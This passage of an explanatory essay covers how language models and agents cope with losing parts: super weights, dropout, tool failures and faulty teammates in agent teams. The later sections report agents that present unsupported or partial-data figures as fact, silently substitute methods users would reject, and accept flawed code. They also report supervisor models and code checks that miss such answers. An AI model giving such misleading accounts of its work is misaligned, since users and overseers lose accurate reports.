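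Yu and colleagues also removed the super weight but restored the super activation. Average accuracy rose to about 50 per cent, recovering about 42 per cent of the loss. These figures may be too high. Two of the seven scores match the intact model's to two decimal places while the other five are much lower, so there may be a copying error. Even without an error, most of the loss remained, so the super weight must also act in some other way.

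Since the super activation is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the text to later layers. It resembles Nif in adult finches, whose song needs Nif's activity but no information from it. The finches' neurons could readjust to the loss within days, but a model with fixed weights cannot, and every later layer receives the same altered stream, so potential backups are probably disabled along with the parts they would replace.

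*Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) confirmed the collapse in five models. In OLMo-7B, removing the super weights raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, but the score on one multiple-choice test fell only from 73.3 to 60.5 per cent. Multiple-choice scores can therefore understate even this kind of damage.

In five other models, removing the largest weights had no measurable effect. Subramanian and colleagues conclude that not all models depend on super weights. But they chose which weights to remove by size alone, and Yu and colleagues had already found that a super weight need not be the largest, so the test could have missed some. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) provides stronger evidence that models differ. Removing the most active position in the stream of LLaDA-8B reduced its output to repetitive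 loops, while the equivalent removal in Llama-3.1-8B reduced accuracy only slightly.

*Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) reports that fine-tuning restored the super weight in Llama-2-7B to within 0.0001 of its original value, but this was not enough to bring back the layer's normal activity. Training only the most important weights also works poorly. When Subramanian and colleagues trained up to 8,192 of the largest weights in an intact OLMo-1B and froze the rest, accuracy fell from 61 per cent to about 25 per cent, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 random weights in the same parts of the model instead raised accuracy from 61 to 64 per cent.

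### Training with parts missing

Developers can try to prevent such dependence with dropout, which switches off a different random set of units at each training step. Suppose ten units carry the same signal, with a value of 1, and the network has to output that value. Each unit has a weight, and the ten weights add up to 1. Training switches off each unit half the time and doubles the output of those that remain, which keeps the average output correct. The average squared error is then

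sum of the squared weights

With dropout, the error is 1² = 1 if one unit has all the weight and 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 if the ten units share it equally, so training favours sharing. Without dropout, the error is 0 in both cases and training favours neither. After training, losing one unit reduces the output by a tenth if the units share the weight equally. If one unit has all the weight, losing that unit removes the whole output.

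Spreading one signal across ten units reduces capacity, because those units could have carried ten signals. Preparing for a loss can also reduce accuracy while every part works, as it did in the earlier example of a network with two correlated signals. Dropout prepares a network only for scattered losses. If all ten units depend on one part that never drops out in training, that part's failure still disables them all.

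Evidence from language models is limited. Lad and colleagues found that GPT-2 tolerates the loss of a layer better than Pythia does, and they suspect that training with dropout made GPT-2 more redundant. But they also point out that GPT-2's layers contain fewer weights. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a Pythia model of similar size has 24, so deleting one layer from GPT-2 removes about half as large a share of the model. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so some tolerance develops without it.

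Developers can prepare a model for losing whole layers by skipping layers at random during training. Gromov and colleagues proposed this as a way to make models use their layers more evenly, but did not test it. It should help most with the kind of pruning they studied. It could also make some reasoning harder, because a model that must work without any given layer cannot rely on that layer alone for an essential step. Other layers would have to repeat the step, leaving fewer layers for calculations that need many steps in sequence.

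## Language-model agents that lose a tool or a teammate

A language-model agent works through a task in steps, using tools such as a search engine, a calculator or a database. The model writes a request, and other software carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model reads before its next step. When a tool fails, the model is undamaged, unlike a pruned one. Its weights stay fixed, so it has to adapt by using the record of what has happened so far, as LocoFormer does. The agent can retry the tool, switch to another, do the work by reasoning, report that it cannot finish, or give an answer it has no basis for.

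### Multiplying without a calculator

Suppose an agent needs to multiply 45,465 by 5,487 and its calculator has stopped working. A model that knows long multiplication can write out the steps:

45,465 × 5,000 = 227,325,000

45,465 × 400 = 18,186,000

45,465 × 80 = 3,637,200

45,465 × 7 = 318,255

total = 249,466,455

The first four lines take 20 multiplications of one digit by another, and the total has nine columns to add. Counting each carry as part of its step, that makes 29 steps. If the model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects a mistake, its chance of a correct answer is

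0.99²⁹ ≈ 0.75

A calculation of 50 steps would succeed only about 61 per cent of the time, because 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

A model that knows a way to check its work can do better. One old method is to add up the digits of each number until a single digit remains. Both 45,465 and 5,487 give 6, and 6 × 6 = 36, which gives 9. The digits of the answer add up to 45, which also gives 9, so the answer passes. About one wrong answer in nine would pass by chance. If the agent recalculates from the beginning until an answer passes, and makes no mistakes in the check, its chance of ending with the correct answer is

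0.75 ÷ (0.75 + 0.25 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.96

The substitute is now more accurate but takes more work. It is available only because the missing tool performed a calculation. An agent that loses its only source for today's weather cannot replace it by reasoning.

### Tools missing from the list

Treviño, Contant and colleagues tested both kinds of loss in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models* (2025). They wrote 575 tasks for a collection of 906 real tools, then removed a necessary tool from the list they gave the model. In 261 tasks, an ordinary person could easily have done the missing tool's job, such as adding 1 and 1. The other 314 were missing a tool whose job an ordinary person could not easily do, such as simulating a rocket launch.

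| Model | Success with all tools | Success without an easily replaced tool | Success without a hard-to-replace tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67% | 41% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | 68% | 44% | 11% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 54% | 23% | 6% |

The models kept much more of their success when the lost function was simple. However, the scores with all tools combine both groups of tasks, so the second group may have been harder to begin with.

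Recognising that a tool was missing did not lead to more success. When the researchers asked Claude whether it had the right tools for tasks where a hard-to-replace tool was missing, it answered "no" or "I don't know" 85 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for GPT-4o. Yet GPT-4o completed slightly more of these tasks. Allowing the models to ask a person for help made almost no difference when a tool was missing. In the tasks where Claude usually recognised the problem, it asked for help only 27 per cent of the time.

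### Faults with and without an error message

A missing tool leaves a visible gap in the agent's list of tools, but a tool can also keep responding and return wrong information. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compared these situations in 1,920 trials with six models on 24 multi-step tasks. In most trials, a tool failed once partway through. Three of the faults (a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input) produced an error message. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60 per cent.

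The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials with an error message and 58.8 per cent of trials with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8 per cent of trials where the tool had worked, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values may have been false alarms.

To measure recovery, Kraishan checked whether the agent left files, bookings and other records in the same state as in a run without a fault. Two fault-free runs matched only 63.3 per cent of the time. A missing tool lowered this to 39.9 per cent. The other faults, including wrong values at 60.4 per cent, had no clear effect. But this measure doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so it can't detect a wrong value that the agent only passes on.

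Agents rarely repeated exactly the same call three times in a row, but in up to 22.2 per cent of trials they called the same tool at least three times running, usually with different inputs. They took about 1.5 more steps on average when a tool was missing.

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) also varied how long a fault lasted. A retry could fix a temporary fault, but after a permanent one the agent had to use another tool or, if there was none, stop. In a silent fault, the tool returned well-formed but wrong data, such as a negative number of items in stock. The researchers ran 400 tasks with simulated tools under each condition, then repeated the tests with a prompt that warned the agent about possible tool failures and outlined ways to recover.

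| Model | No fault | Error message, temporary | Error message, permanent | Silent, temporary | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 5.8% | 6.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3% | 75.5% | 39.5% | 27.8% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 59.8% | 30.0% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 34.0% |

When a silent fault was temporary, Gemini succeeded more than six times as often with the warning as without it. The model's weights had not changed, so it already had much of the ability it needed but had not been using it.

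A vaguer instruction may not be enough. Kraishan added a line asking two of the models to check each result briefly, and they noticed wrong values no more often than before. Zhu's prompt was more specific, and a negative stock count is easier to spot than a plausible number. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes monitoring software that gave more targeted help on the tasks Zhu and colleagues designed. It attached a note to the faulty result on what was wrong and which tools could help. Across four models, the success rate rose from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent.

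### When agents give unsupported answers

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, examined how agents' attempts end after a fault. Four models worked on 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, in 2,100 runs with nine kinds of fault. The researchers counted a run as a fabrication if the agent presented wrong or unsupported values as fact, and as an honest failure if it reported a problem or gave no result.

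| Fault | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only part of the data returned | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Access to a file denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| All nine faults | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% |

In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table. The agent added them up and reported the sum, $32,000, as total revenue, when the correct figure was $48,750. Calling this "fabrication" is harsh, since the agent invented none of the numbers, but the total would mislead a user as badly as an invented one.

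To check that the returned data caused the difference, Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2 per cent of runs after partial data, 19.8 per cent after an empty result and 16.0 per cent after a refusal. The agents seldom tested whether the data was sound. After partial or garbled data, they repeated the call at most once in 91 per cent of runs.

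Telling agents never to fabricate values lowered the overall rate from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent, but did not help with partial data. An agent can follow this instruction only if it notices that something is missing.

### Whether prior skill explains recovery

Stopping the models from reasoning in writing before they acted raised the fabrication rate to 25.6 per cent but left the share of correct answers almost unchanged. Kraishan, by contrast, found that models trained to reason at length noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same families. The reasoning models changed their next action more often but recovered no more often. Kaynar's team compared the same models with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared models with different training.

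Larger models do not necessarily recover much better from faults. Among Zhu's six open-weight models, a tenfold increase in size went with a gain of about 18 percentage points in success rate without faults, but only 5 points in recovery rate. Iannillo (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, based faults on problems reported in 1,774 open-source projects that connect models to tools. These faults lowered the average completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a model with 120 billion weights kept no larger share of its score than one with 20 billion. Both comparisons involve few models, so differences other than size could have affected the results.

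More specific skills are a better explanation. Kaynar and colleagues first blocked agents from changing the permissions on a locked file, then allowed it. DeepSeek-V4's success rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent, but Llama-3.1-8B could make little use of the new option, and its success rose only from 0 to 4.2 per cent.

Practice with failures can develop such skills. For *PALADIN* (2025), researchers inserted errors into records of agents using tools and had GPT-5 write suitable recoveries. Training on these examples raised the recovery rate from 23.75 to 89.86 per cent, according to Kraishan. The researchers also compiled more than 55 sample failures with ways to recover from each, so the gain may depend on how closely new faults resemble the samples. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reported a much smaller gain from a different method, training Qwen3-8B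 on its own errors, which raised its recovery rate by 5.7 percentage points.

*Bench2Robust* (2026) separates the effect of knowing the alternatives from the effect of training. It gives the agent a map of which tools can replace which, and statistics on how often recovery has worked. This helped most with several kinds of fault that produced an error message. Training added more when the tool returned false information, where the agent has to detect the fault before a list of alternatives can help.

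More alternatives do not always make recovery easier. Zhu's agents did best when a failed tool had a simple replacement. They did worse when it had none, and also when the alternatives formed long, interlocking sequences, because finding a sequence that worked then took more planning.

### Teams with a faulty or missing member

Developers also build teams of agents, often copies of one model with different instructions, that divide up a task. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one member of a team unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. They tested six systems built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

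| Team structure | How the agents communicate | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | All exchange messages as equals | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | A higher-level agent receives work from others, who also communicate with each other | 5.5% |

The researchers attribute the hierarchical teams' resilience to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can reject a bad one. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, because one linear and one flat system did only programming, where a faulty agent did the most harm, while both hierarchical systems did all four types of task.

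Checking helped the weaker team structures. In one linear team, a programmer with faulty instructions lowered the coding score from 76.2 to 43.3. It rose to 75.0 when every agent could challenge the others' work and an extra agent inspected all the messages. One inserted error even helped, because a teammate noticed it and asked for a correction, and the revised program also fixed an older bug that nobody had mentioned. But agents accepted wrong code when it carried a comment saying its bug had been corrected.

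In *Agents that Matter* (2026), Lu, Huang and colleagues removed members altogether from teams running on GPT-5.4. Coding teams did very badly or failed completely without their only programmer, and so did teams that lost a coordinator they depended on. In a team for office tasks, two agents had the same role, and the second added nothing while the first was present. Removing one member at a time therefore made both look unimportant, as can happen with GPT-2's name mover heads and backup heads.

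Losing a member can also help. Removing the least useful agent from the office teams raised the success rate by 3.5 percentage points and cut the amount of text the models processed by 26.5 per cent. Another model's predictions of the effect of a removal were too unreliable to replace testing it. In a planning game, they were wrong in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success for reduced teams that failed.

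Teams of newer models still have trouble when a teammate makes a plausible mistake. In *Beyond Perfect Teammates*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 1,000 tasks in which a main agent had to gather facts from several others. One teammate ignored the first request, gave an incomplete answer, or answered about the wrong place, period or measure. For example, it might report April's clearance check when the main agent needed March's. The main agent could always get the right information by asking again.

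| Main agent | Reliable teammates | First request ignored | Incomplete answer | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 95.8% | 95.7% | 90.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7% | 97.4% | 77.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.3% | 99.1% | 88.5% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 76.1% | 47.5% | 7.7% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did almost equally well with reliable teammates, so skill at the task does not explain why their results differed when an answer had the wrong context. They differed in how often they questioned the answer, with Claude following up in 90.8 per cent of these tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 46.6 per cent.

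The researchers then gave six models increasingly specific help with the wrong-context tasks, from a hint that something was wrong to an instruction on what to do. Four came close to their normal accuracy. The other two remained far below it even with the full instruction, so they must also have had trouble carrying out the correction or using the new facts. GPT-5.6 Sol had handled a single ignored request almost perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 19.6 per cent when three teammates failed in different ways during the same task.

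### When a workable substitute is unacceptable

An agent can finish a task in a way its user would have rejected. Long multiplication may be good enough for a rough estimate but not for an invoice. If the agent gives only the final number, the user cannot tell whether it came from a calculator or from 29 steps that might contain a mistake. A user who knew the calculator had failed could check the result or wait for the repair. A substitute that goes beyond what the user has permitted is unacceptable even if it works.

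Outside checks catch some hidden failures. Kaynar and colleagues had a stronger model supervise their agents, and used ordinary code to check whether the figures in an answer appeared in the tools' output or followed from it. Correct answers rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and fabrications fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. But with partial data, the fabrication rate fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. The supervisor stepped in only after an error message, which partial data does not produce, and the code check accepts a total such as $32,000 because it follows from the rows the agent received.
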